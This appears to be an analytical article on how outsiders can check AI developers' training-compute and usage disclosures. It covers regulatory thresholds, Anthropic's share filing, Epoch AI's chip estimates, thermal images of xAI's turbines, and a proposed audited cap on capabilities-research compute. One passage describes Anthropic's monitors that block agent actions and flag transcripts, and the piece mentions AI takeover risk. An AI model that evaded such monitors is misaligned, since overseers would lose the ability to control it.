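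Loss figures are weak evidence of training compute. For a given design and body of text, loss falls predictably as compute rises, so a sudden drop suggests either a much larger run or a better method. OpenAI attributes its rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, without separating the two. Nesov took Opus 5.5's loss on Anthropic's curve as a sign that the company had found more efficient methods, but the same curve could also mean that it had used more chips.

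The bigger problem, which Kaplan raised, is that reinforcement learning uses compute but leaves pre-training loss unchanged. In his figures, as reported by IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi noted that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. California counts reinforcement learning compute towards its threshold, so two models with identical loss could be on opposite sides of it.

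Comparing companies' figures is also hard because developers break text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token is higher even if it understands the text equally well. Kaplan plots Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves on separate charts. Even OpenAI's own curve drew doubts, because the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Thezvi thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI admitted testing on only a small amount of text.

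Microsoft has shown that base models from different companies can be compared directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokeniser, and got 0.819, which it said was close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this access a special case. For wider use, he suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which removes the effect of token length, and agreeing on different test texts. Even then, outsiders couldn't repeat the test on a closed model, because developers rarely give the public access to the version before post-training. They would still have to rely on the companies' own results, but the companies would all be reporting the same measure.

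Publishing the figures put some pressure on competitors. Thezvi called on Anthropic to follow OpenAI, but warned that securities law might keep it silent until 14 December because it had recently sold shares to the public. Anthropic published on 4 December. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's curve starts with Claude 1 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The curve gave outsiders early information about those three models, including that the November one was a marked improvement on Fable 5.2, but not how much compute any of them had used.

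### What belongs in the count

Even complete records wouldn't settle whether a model near a threshold had crossed it, because people disagree about which operations to count. The table continues the invented example of a model with 300 billion active parameters. When the model generates text without learning from it, it performs two operations per active parameter for each token, instead of six.

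| Activity | Calculation | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 50 trillion tokens | 6 × 300 billion × 50 trillion | 9.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: learning from 3 trillion tokens of attempts | 6 × 300 billion × 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 12 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 300 billion × 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
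| Writing 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text with an older model of the same size | 2 × 300 billion × 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^26 |
| Training a larger teacher model | Taken from the teacher's own record | 3.0 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from some of them. The developer in the table stays under 10^26 if it counts only the compute used for learning, but crosses the threshold if it also counts the compute used to produce the attempts. A natural reading of California's definition covers both. The developer would have good reason to argue for counting only the learning, and a reader who saw a single published total couldn't tell whether it included the attempts.

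The European count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, while California's definition doesn't mention it. Developers discard much of the text they generate. If they count only what they keep, a developer that generated 10 trillion tokens to get one trillion good ones would report a tenth of the compute it used to generate them. Counting all of it seems more sensible, because the developer couldn't have obtained the good text without generating the rest.

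Distillation makes the largest difference to the total if the count includes the teacher's training, as Casper and colleagues propose. The case for including it is that the student acquires abilities produced with the teacher's compute. However, the same operations would then count again for every student, and a very small model could exceed the threshold because its teacher did. DeepSeek reports 5,000 hours for V3's post-training, which is far too few to have covered much of the training of R1, its teacher. If the teacher counts, V3's total is higher than 3.4 × 10^24 operations, by an amount that can't be calculated from DeepSeek's published costs.

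Whether to count a teacher model's training compute could also matter for McCandlish's claim. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling Mythos 5, which he thinks took more than 10^26 operations. If he is right on both points, Opus 4.8 would be under California's threshold by Anthropic's count but over it if Mythos 5's compute were included. This is one commenter's speculation, but it shows why "most of the Claude models" is hard to interpret without knowing how compute was counted.

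Developers also keep training a model after they release it. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a first version and the same amount again for each of two updates. The third version took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but a developer that restarts the count at every release would report 4 × 10^25 three times. California's definition prevents this by adding the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. Outsiders would still need to know which model was built from which, and at present they can only guess. Nesov thinks that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training, and that Opus 5.0 may have been an earlier stage of Opus 5.5.

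A developer may spread one training run over several data centres. Any reasonable rule would count the parts as one run, so the total is unchanged but harder to confirm. Each company that rents out computing can confirm only the share it supplied, and a reader who has confirmation from two companies doesn't know whether a third was involved.

A shared rule for what counts as training compute would help, but an itemised record is useful without one, because readers in the EU and California could each add up the items their own law includes. DeepSeek's cost table is a small example, listing pre-training, training on longer texts and post-training separately.

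### Where should the threshold be?

Anthropic supported a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point when California was writing its law. It now wants 10^25, because more efficient training has allowed capable models to fall below the higher threshold. Nesov estimates that with the methods developers found in 2026, training a model of the same strength takes about a third of the compute. On that estimate, a model as strong as Fable 5.0, which he thinks took 3 × 10^26 operations, would now take 10^26. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25, well under California's threshold. McCandlish therefore also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

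BackslashN concluded that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may fail, because dangerous models will soon need less compute than the monitors look for. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. The most capable models still need a lot of compute, even with the new methods.

Sacks argued that a threshold of 10^25 would impose rules meant for the most advanced systems on smaller firms and independent developers, who could less easily afford to comply than rich laboratories. At DeepSeek's training speed and its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a final training run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $16 million, and one of 10^26 roughly $160 million. A well-funded start-up could afford the first, so his worry has some basis. But IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as applying to large AI developers. If "large"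 depends on revenue, as it does in California, a small company could exceed 10^25 without taking on the duties that Sacks has in mind.

He also relied on the size of the gap between the threshold and the leading models. If leading models took 10^27 operations, a threshold of 10^25 would be a hundred times lower and would cover many ordinary models. If many leading models took between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, the threshold would be only five to ten times lower and would cover far fewer ordinary models. Developers could largely resolve this part of the disagreement by publishing approximate training-compute totals for models already on sale.

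A lower threshold would also make the developer with the 9 × 10^25 model much easier to check. Under California's present rule, it can stay below the threshold by leaving out some reinforcement learning or assuming slightly lower utilisation. With a threshold of 10^25, it would have to hide almost nine-tenths of its compute, which even a crude outside estimate could expose. The close cases would then be models trained with around 10^25 operations. More companies can afford to train those, including some that, like DeepSeek, release their models openly, so anyone can count the parameters.

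## What can outsiders check in published usage figures?

Outsiders can check some usage figures better than they can check a total for training compute, because everyday use involves people who don't work for the company. Users answer surveys, investors receive accounts, and neighbours can see a power plant. Outsiders can often use this evidence to check the rough size of a company's operation, but they can rarely check how the company divides it between customers, research and safety work. Proposed caps on research would depend on that division.

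### User counts and the 45 million threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its strictest duties only on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create for society, pay for a yearly outside audit and open their data to vetted researchers. At least every six months, all but the smallest platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly user count for the previous six months. The figure that triggers the duties is therefore public, unlike the training-compute figures that developers send to the European Commission under the AI Act.

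Under the DSA, services count people rather than visits. An active user of a platform is someone who posts something there or sees something it hosts, and an active user of a search engine is someone who enters a query and sees results. Under the law's introductory text, services should count a person once even if she uses both the website and the app, and may leave out bots where they can. They don't have to track people for this purpose, so a service whose visitors don't log in has to estimate how many devices belong to the same person. If 60 million devices visit it in a month, an estimate of 1.25 devices per person gives 48 million users, which is over the threshold, but an estimate of 1.4 gives about 43 million, which is under.

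Zalando, a German online fashion shop, went to court over its user count. It sells its own stock and lets other companies sell through its site, but the DSA treats it as a platform only for the second activity. More than 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando initially argued that only about 30 million of them counted, based on the value of the outside companies' sales. The Commission used the higher number and designated Zalando a very large platform in April 2023. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025. It reasoned that because Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen the outside companies' products, the Commission could assume that all of them had. Zalando said it would appeal.

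Under the ruling, a company that doesn't keep the records needed to separate two groups of users can't fill the gap with an estimate that suits it. A rule on compute could work the same way, by treating every chip-hour of uncertain purpose as capabilities research.

OpenAI publishes a separate user count for ChatGPT's search function. It was 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, and 120.4 million for the following six months. By March 2026 it was 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot with that status, and the extra duties apply from January 2027.

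OpenAI had published the number itself, but deciding what kind of service ChatGPT was took time. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission concluded it is a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a question. About ten months passed between the first published figure above the 45 million threshold and the designation. Anyone could see from the published figures that ChatGPT search had passed the threshold, but the duties did not apply until the Commission designated it.

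The figure of 159.1 million also covers only some of the people who use ChatGPT, because the chat interface doesn't necessarily search the web, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The share of users counted depends partly on product design. If OpenAI made ChatGPT answer more questions without searching, the count would fall even if just as many people used it. There is no sign that OpenAI has tried this, and the count would have to fall by 72% to get below the threshold.

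Roblox, a games platform that the Commission designated on the same day, is much closer to the threshold. It estimated its EU audience at 46.6 million, so a 3.5% reduction would take it below 45 million. A slightly different way of identifying players with two accounts might be enough. Roblox has a reason to look for one, because the Commission can revoke a designation if a service stays below the threshold for a year. Even so, Roblox itself reported crossing the threshold that brought it under the stricter rules, as did OpenAI and Reddit, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

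Outsiders can check such counts against independent population surveys. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74, or about 108 million, used generative AI tools in 2025. OpenAI's count for the middle of that year is somewhat higher, at 120.4 million, even though it covers only ChatGPT's search function. Children under 16, rapid growth after the survey and people whom OpenAI counted twice may each explain part of the gap. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, so OpenAI is unlikely to have invented its total. But a survey can't confirm how many people used search, because many won't know whether ChatGPT searched the web before answering.

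Under the DSA, the Commission and the Irish regulator, which supervise ChatGPT together, can ask OpenAI to explain how it calculated its user numbers and provide evidence for them. From January, vetted researchers will be able to request data, but only to study risks to society, which probably doesn't include recounting the users.

### Anthropic's September measurements

Anthropic's voluntary measurements of September 2026 covered three subjects, including compute. From 13 to 20 July 2026, 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations as examples of that work. Of the research compute that AI agents directed, 12% went to safety.

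Readers can combine these percentages to estimate an upper limit on the agents' share of research compute. If the agents' compute is part of the research total, it can't be much more than half of it, because spending 12% of that half on safety work would already account for the 6% overall. At exactly half, the compute that people directed would have included no safety work, which is hard to believe. Agents therefore probably directed well under half of Anthropic's research compute that week.

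No outside evidence shows whether the 6% is right. Evaluations are the most doubtful item, since the same test can serve both safety and capabilities research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls its estimates conservative and acknowledges that the industry has no standard method. It also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. One week may also not be typical. A large training run starting on the 21st would have lowered the following week's safety share even if nobody had cut safety work.

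Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. "Leads" is AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic assigned the levels by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Outsiders who haven't seen those records can follow the trend but can't repeat the assessment, and a change in how Anthropic rates the work would also affect the trend.

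The figures on oversight of agents allow more cross-checking because there are several of them. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second monitor reads transcripts afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 a week, and Business Today reports that it flags one or two in every 1,000. Together, these two figures imply that it reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent would have to produce a new one every three to six minutes. The transcripts may be short, or the second monitor may cover many agents on other platforms. Anthropic could settle this by saying what it counts as a transcript. In either case, only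 about 50 cases a week reach a human reviewer.

### The share filing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must submit before it first sells shares to the public, and a week later it added third-quarter results. These figures carry more legal weight because US law penalises false statements to investors. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that auditors have checked the annual accounts but not the 2026 results.

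Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* in Financial Express. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, used the filing to estimate how that spending was divided.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
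|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 66% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% |

The total and the cost of serving customers come from the filing. Tom's Hardware estimated the most that free access could have cost, then subtracted that and the cost of serving customers from the total. Because it subtracted the highest plausible amounts, the remaining $5.93 billion is a minimum for training, research and internal use. By the same method, their share was about 51% a year earlier.

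Anthropic's 66% includes capabilities research, safety research and whatever else its own staff do with Claude, from writing code to answering email. The 66% in Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure is for capabilities research alone.

Outsiders can compare the filing with the September measurements on one point, research compute. If safety work took 6% of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic spent about $360 million on computing for safety in the half-year, or 4% of its whole compute bill. This figure is rough because the July week falls just after the half-year ended, and Anthropic may not have counted all internal use of Claude as research when it calculated the 6%.

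A cap on research would also probably count chip-hours, while accounts are in dollars, and research can take a different share of each. Suppose a company uses 30 million chip-hours at $2 each for research and 10 million at $4 each to serve customers. Research then takes 60% of the spending but 75% of the hours. Converting Anthropic's spending into chip-hours would require knowing which chips it uses for each purpose. Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Tom's Hardware found neither the proportions nor the power capacity in the filing. Anthropic calls its compute a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

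Prices can also change quickly. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic's compute costs rose 64% in the second quarter of 2026 and 77% in the third. From the half-year total, a reader can calculate that the company spent about $3.4 billion in the first quarter, $5.6 billion in the second and $9.8 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Because about half of that quarter's spending went to this more expensive capacity, the number of compute hours must have grown more slowly than spending.

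Spending figures also reflect how much computing capacity a company has available more than how much it uses. Anthropic records most of its compute costs when a supplier makes the capacity available, so an idle chip costs as much as a busy one. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accounting rules treat such leases more like investments, whose cost a company spreads over time. If reported compute costs fall one quarter, the reason may be a change in contract type rather than a cut in research.

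Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, think the filing leaves out the most useful operating figures. It doesn't give the number of tokens Anthropic's models processed for customers, the revenue and cost per token, or how much of the contracted capacity suppliers have delivered. US rules already require oil and gas producers to report their output, average sale price and average production cost, using common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want the same for AI companies, including an agreed definition of a token. They also object that Anthropic hasn't attached its contracts with the cloud companies that supply its computing power, although the rules require a business to disclose contracts on which it substantially depends.

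Their concern is whether investors can tell if this capacity will earn a return, but token counts would also help outsiders detect gaming. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a model with 300 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 10^26 operations to process 10^15 tokens for customers in a quarter. An outsider could compare that with the compute the company says it used to serve customers. If a company announced that it had moved a fifth of its chips from research to customers and the token count stayed flat, outsiders would have reason to question the announcement. A rising count would be weaker evidence that the chips had moved, since more efficient serving could also raise it. Anthropic would have an understandable objection to publishing cost per token, because competitors could use it to work out how far they could undercut its prices.

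### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates, in H100-equivalents based on the chips' rated speed, how much computing power is available to the leading developers.

Epoch's calculation for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling that year. It then divides the power capacity by the power each type of chip draws, including the chip's share of the server and other equipment, to get the number of chips. The middle estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% probability range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch also made a separate estimate of 1.64 million, based on likely rental prices and press reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The two methods agreed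 less well for the end of 2024, when they gave 384,000 and 506,000.

Anthropic's computing capacity was harder to estimate because Epoch had no power figure from the company. It relied on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because a competitor is not a neutral source, Epoch allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It also had to guess how much of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newer ones. Epoch's middle values give about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

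Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives more tentative figures for the others.

| Developer | Estimate for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Its own power figures | Which chips it rents |
| Anthropic | About 1.2 million | OpenAI's memo; size of an Amazon site in Indiana | A competitor supplied the power figure |
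| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Size of its data centres in Memphis | How much it uses at smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business | How Google divides the rest |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI | Meta owned about 2.3 million | How much goes to advertising and feeds |

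The estimates are weakest for Google and Meta, where outsiders have good evidence of how many chips the parent company owns but not of what it does with them.

Anthropic's filing lets outsiders check some of this work. Epoch used a press report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and allowed for a true figure between about $5.7 and $8.2 billion. A draft of the prospectus put the year's spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.3 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. That is 7% above the press report and within Epoch's range. In May, Epoch repeated a report that spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The filing implies $3.4 billion and $5.6 billion for those quarters.

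The filing doesn't confirm the number of chips. If Anthropic had 1.2 million H100-equivalents throughout the first quarter, its $3.4 billion works out at about $1.30 per chip-hour. Epoch assumed between $1.50 and $2.50 for 2024. Anthropic may pay that little, because computing gets cheaper each year and Amazon's and Google's chips cost less than Nvidia's. Or the estimate of 1.2 million may be too high. Epoch had noticed that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to OpenAI's memo, but only 42% of OpenAI's spending according to the press reports. The draft prospectus raises the spending figure to 45%, which leaves most of the discrepancy unexplained.

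Comparing developers is difficult too, because their totals don't cover the same things. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that computing, so Epoch includes it in Anthropic's total. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in a similar way, but OpenAI doesn't pay for the computing and Epoch leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter.

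An outsider could use these estimates to challenge a developer that claimed to have half as many chips as it had. For OpenAI, a 10% error would fall within the estimate's range, so an outsider couldn't detect it. Even an exact total wouldn't show whether a company had moved chips from serving customers to research, because the total would stay the same.

### Satellites, power and the turbines in Memphis

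Data centres are hard to hide, and analysts can estimate how much power one could handle by counting the cooling units in a satellite image, since almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. They can compare the estimate with building permits and the electricity company's stated supply plans. Epoch used methods like these to estimate that the Indiana site Amazon built for Anthropic had over 600 megawatts of capacity in late 2025 and about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. However, ordinary images show capacity better than use, because a cooling unit looks much the same from above whether the hall beneath it is full or empty.

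Heat is better evidence of use, as campaigners in Memphis, Tennessee, showed in 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI had opened its Colossus data centre there the year before and was powering it partly with gas turbines, because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity at first. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and large ones normally need an air permit. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, obtained aerial photographs taken in March that showed 35, with a combined capacity of 421 megawatts. The mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were on and xAI was storing the others at the site. The group then published thermal images in which 33 turbines were giving off heat.

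The campaigners didn't need xAI's cooperation for any of this. They had a public application with a number in it, an official's public statement, and pictures that contradicted that statement. Few disputes about AI companies' records have been so simple, and newspaper readers could easily understand the evidence.

But the images didn't prove that xAI had broken a rule. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues the permits, held that a turbine needed no permit if it stayed in one place for less than a year, because it then counted as a temporary, movable engine. On 2 July 2025 the department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had already announced plans to sue. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency made clear in a new rule on gas turbines that such machines need permits even if they are portable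 or temporary. By then xAI had also installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state officials accepted the same exemption.

The dispute had moved from the number of turbines to the meaning of "temporary". The campaigners won the argument over the number within weeks, but the argument over "temporary" lasted until the following January and took a federal agency to settle. A dispute over a research cap could move in the same way, from the number of chip-hours to the meaning of "research".

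Turbine capacity also gives a rough idea of computing power. The site had 421 megawatts of turbines, 174 more than the 247 in the permit. Epoch estimates that an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so the extra 174 megawatts could run about 120,000 H100s, not counting cooling. This assumes the turbines run at full output, which a thermal image can't confirm. xAI also took electricity from the grid, so an estimate of the site's total computing power would have to include that supply.

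Heat can't show who is using the chips either. In 2026 xAI, by then part of Musk's company SpaceX, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Anyone still counting turbines to measure xAI's research would have credited xAI with Anthropic's compute. The mistake wouldn't have been visible on camera, but it could be found from Anthropic's share filing, which lists the agreement as worth up to $120.5 billion and running into 2029.

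## Would published compute records hold a company to a research cap?

A photograph can't show whether the chips in Memphis are being used to serve customers or train the next model, so a cap on research needs records from inside the company. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes ways to slow it, published a plan for such records, called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the reports. Dean and Larsen, who wrote the plan, propose then capping the share that goes to capabilities research.

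Lifland, who also writes for the group, gives its reason for capping research rather than just delaying large training runs. He argues that if rules delay only the training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime, and a company can use them all at once when it gets approval for its next run. He calls this a "software overhang". A cap on research compute also slows the experiments that produce those methods.

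### From the job log to the published figure

Under VCAD a company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the details shown in Dean and Larsen's mock-up log. Each research entry also links to whatever started the job and anything the job started. When a model answers a customer or a member of staff, the entry records whether the text feeds into training, and the company keeps the transcript unless it has promised the customer not to store text.

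The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it uses 2 million hours on new chips for research and 25 million hours on H100s for everything else. If a new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes 16.7% of the total. If it counts as 2, research takes 13.8%, which puts the company under a 15% cap with no change in how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates, so an outsider who knows the chips could object to an odd rate. To recompute the share, the outsider would also need the hours on each type of chip, which Dean and Larsen don't include in their list of things to publish.

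Next, AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, running experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and using the company's own models to help with any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, counting spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

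About every two weeks, the company publishes the resulting allocation and an account of its method. A third-party auditor verifies the whole disclosure, which also includes an estimate of the error rate, descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.

That document would be frank by the industry's standards, but a reader without the log still couldn't test the main percentages. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 model developers and found that a reader could directly verify only about 13 of them (21%) from what the developers had released with the documents. The study was a proof of concept with a custom rubric, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much.

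### What the cap would buy

Dean and Larsen illustrate the shift they want with two invented disclosures.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

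The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Even the 20% share in the second disclosure would exceed the 15% cap whose benefits Dean and Larsen estimate. They think such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use this term for a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They call the estimate rough, say they published quickly because of the urgency, and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

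A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research is looser than a cap on the amount. A company with a million equal chips that cuts this share from 66% to 20% goes from 660,000 research chips to 200,000. Once it owns 3.3 million chips, 20% is 660,000 again. Dean and Larsen's example also counts idle chips in the total, so a company at 16% could get just under a 15% cap by installing 7% more racks and leaving them switched off. Both companies would be reporting honestly. If they also had to publish total chip-hours and leave idle chips out of the percentage, outsiders could easily spot either tactic.

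Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that some uses of compute add more to a model's capabilities than others. A capped company would drop its least productive research first, so cutting its research compute by two-thirds would slow its progress by less than two-thirds.

### Six per cent of what?

Dean and Larsen don't expect the basic version of VCAD to work in a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to "~6%", even under that pressure. They don't say in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of. It could mean 6 percentage points of the company's whole compute or 6% of the capabilities figure, and a company near the cap would count as compliant under one reading but not the other.

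| Reported capabilities share | Highest true share if the error is 6 points of all compute | Highest true share if the error is 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 15% | 9.5% |
| 12% | 18% | 12.7% |
| 14% | 20% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 21% | 15.9% |
| 20% | 26% | 21.2% |

A company that reports 14% is certainly within a 15% cap if the error is relative to the reported figure, but it could be at 20% if the error is 6 percentage points of total compute. The second interpretation seems more likely, since hidden or mislabelled work can come from any part of a company's operations and may not shrink when the reported research does. In that case, a company could prove compliance only by reporting 9% or less.

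A company that reported 15% but used 21% would have 40% more research compute than the cap allows, but it wouldn't make 40% more progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so laboratories that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than one might expect. ChinaTalk is arguing that America could tolerate a slowdown, but the same reasoning suggests that a company would gain less from modestly exceeding the cap than the extra compute implies.

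An error of 6 points hardly matters when the shift is large. If a company reported cutting its capabilities share from 66% to 20%, and the true figure was 26%, it would still have cut that share by more than half. VCAD looks much better suited to confirming that a company has slowed down a lot than to deciding whether its share is 14% or 16%. The 6-point figure is what Dean and Larsen hope an audit with extra safeguards can achieve, so somebody reading only the published disclosure would have to allow for a larger error.

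### Thirty project descriptions

Only the disclosure's descriptions of 30 projects let the public look for relabelling. The company draws these projects at random in proportion to compute, so a project that used twice as many hours is twice as likely to be drawn. If a share *s* of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research is really capabilities research, each draw misses it with probability 1 − *s*, and all 30 draws miss it with probability (1 − *s*)^30. This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough if there are many projects.

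| Share mislabelled | Chance that one report misses it all | Chance that five reports in a row miss it all |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 0.1% | practically zero |

Even if a company mislabelled only 2%, the samples in five fortnightly reports, which take ten weeks, would probably include some of it. The percentages in the table are shares of a fairly small category. In Dean and Larsen's second disclosure, non-capabilities research is 11% of all compute. To hide capabilities research equal to 5% of all compute there, a company would have to mislabel 45% of the category, and the chance that a single sample would miss all of it is about one in 80 million.

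Sampling projects in proportion to their compute is important. Suppose a company has one large mislabelled project, with 10% of the compute, and 199 small, correctly labelled ones. If every project were equally likely to be drawn, a sample of 30 would include the large one only 15% of the time. Sampling in proportion to compute would raise that to 96%. Splitting the large project into fifty pieces wouldn't change the chance of drawing at least part of it, because together the pieces use the same compute.

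But readers may not recognise a mislabelled project when it is drawn. If they recognise only a fraction *d* of those they see, the chance of missing everything becomes (1 − *s* × *d*)^30. With 10% mislabelled and readers recognising one in five, a single report fails to expose the mislabelling 55% of the time, compared with 4% if they recognised every one. Splitting a project may help the company here, since a description of one fragment reveals less. More reports may not help much, because wording that misleads readers in one report will probably mislead them in the next.

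The company writes the descriptions. A hypothetical description might read, "Measured how often a coding agent notices planted security flaws, using 4,000 new tasks." That could be accurate, yet the company could also use the same tasks to train its next model to write better code. An auditor with the log could check whether the dataset appears in a later training job, but the public couldn't. The company may not decide to reuse the tasks until months after the report is published, which would make a correct label wrong, so a workable rule would require companies to correct old reports.

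### Where does safety work end?

Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, so work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Their wording isn't quite consistent, though. Capabilities compute is compute with "any positive capabilities effects", but non-capabilities research may have "minimal" capabilities effects, and safety-related use of internal models only has to avoid "significant" ones. A project that makes models slightly better at following instructions is capabilities work under the strictest wording and arguably not under the loosest. They say the exact definition isn't that important as long as nobody can use the exempt compute to advance capabilities a lot. This is reasonable for a company at 30%, but a company at 16% would dispute what counts as "minimal".

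AI Futures Project had proposed a different answer in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper accepts that a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, partly because the company knows more than the regulator and partly because most research is a mixture of the two. It suggests that companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety and publish the code and results of all that work, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then mainly check that a company had published the work, and wouldn't have to decide what kind of research it was. A company that counted capabilities research as safety work would pay for all the compute and give the results to its competitors.

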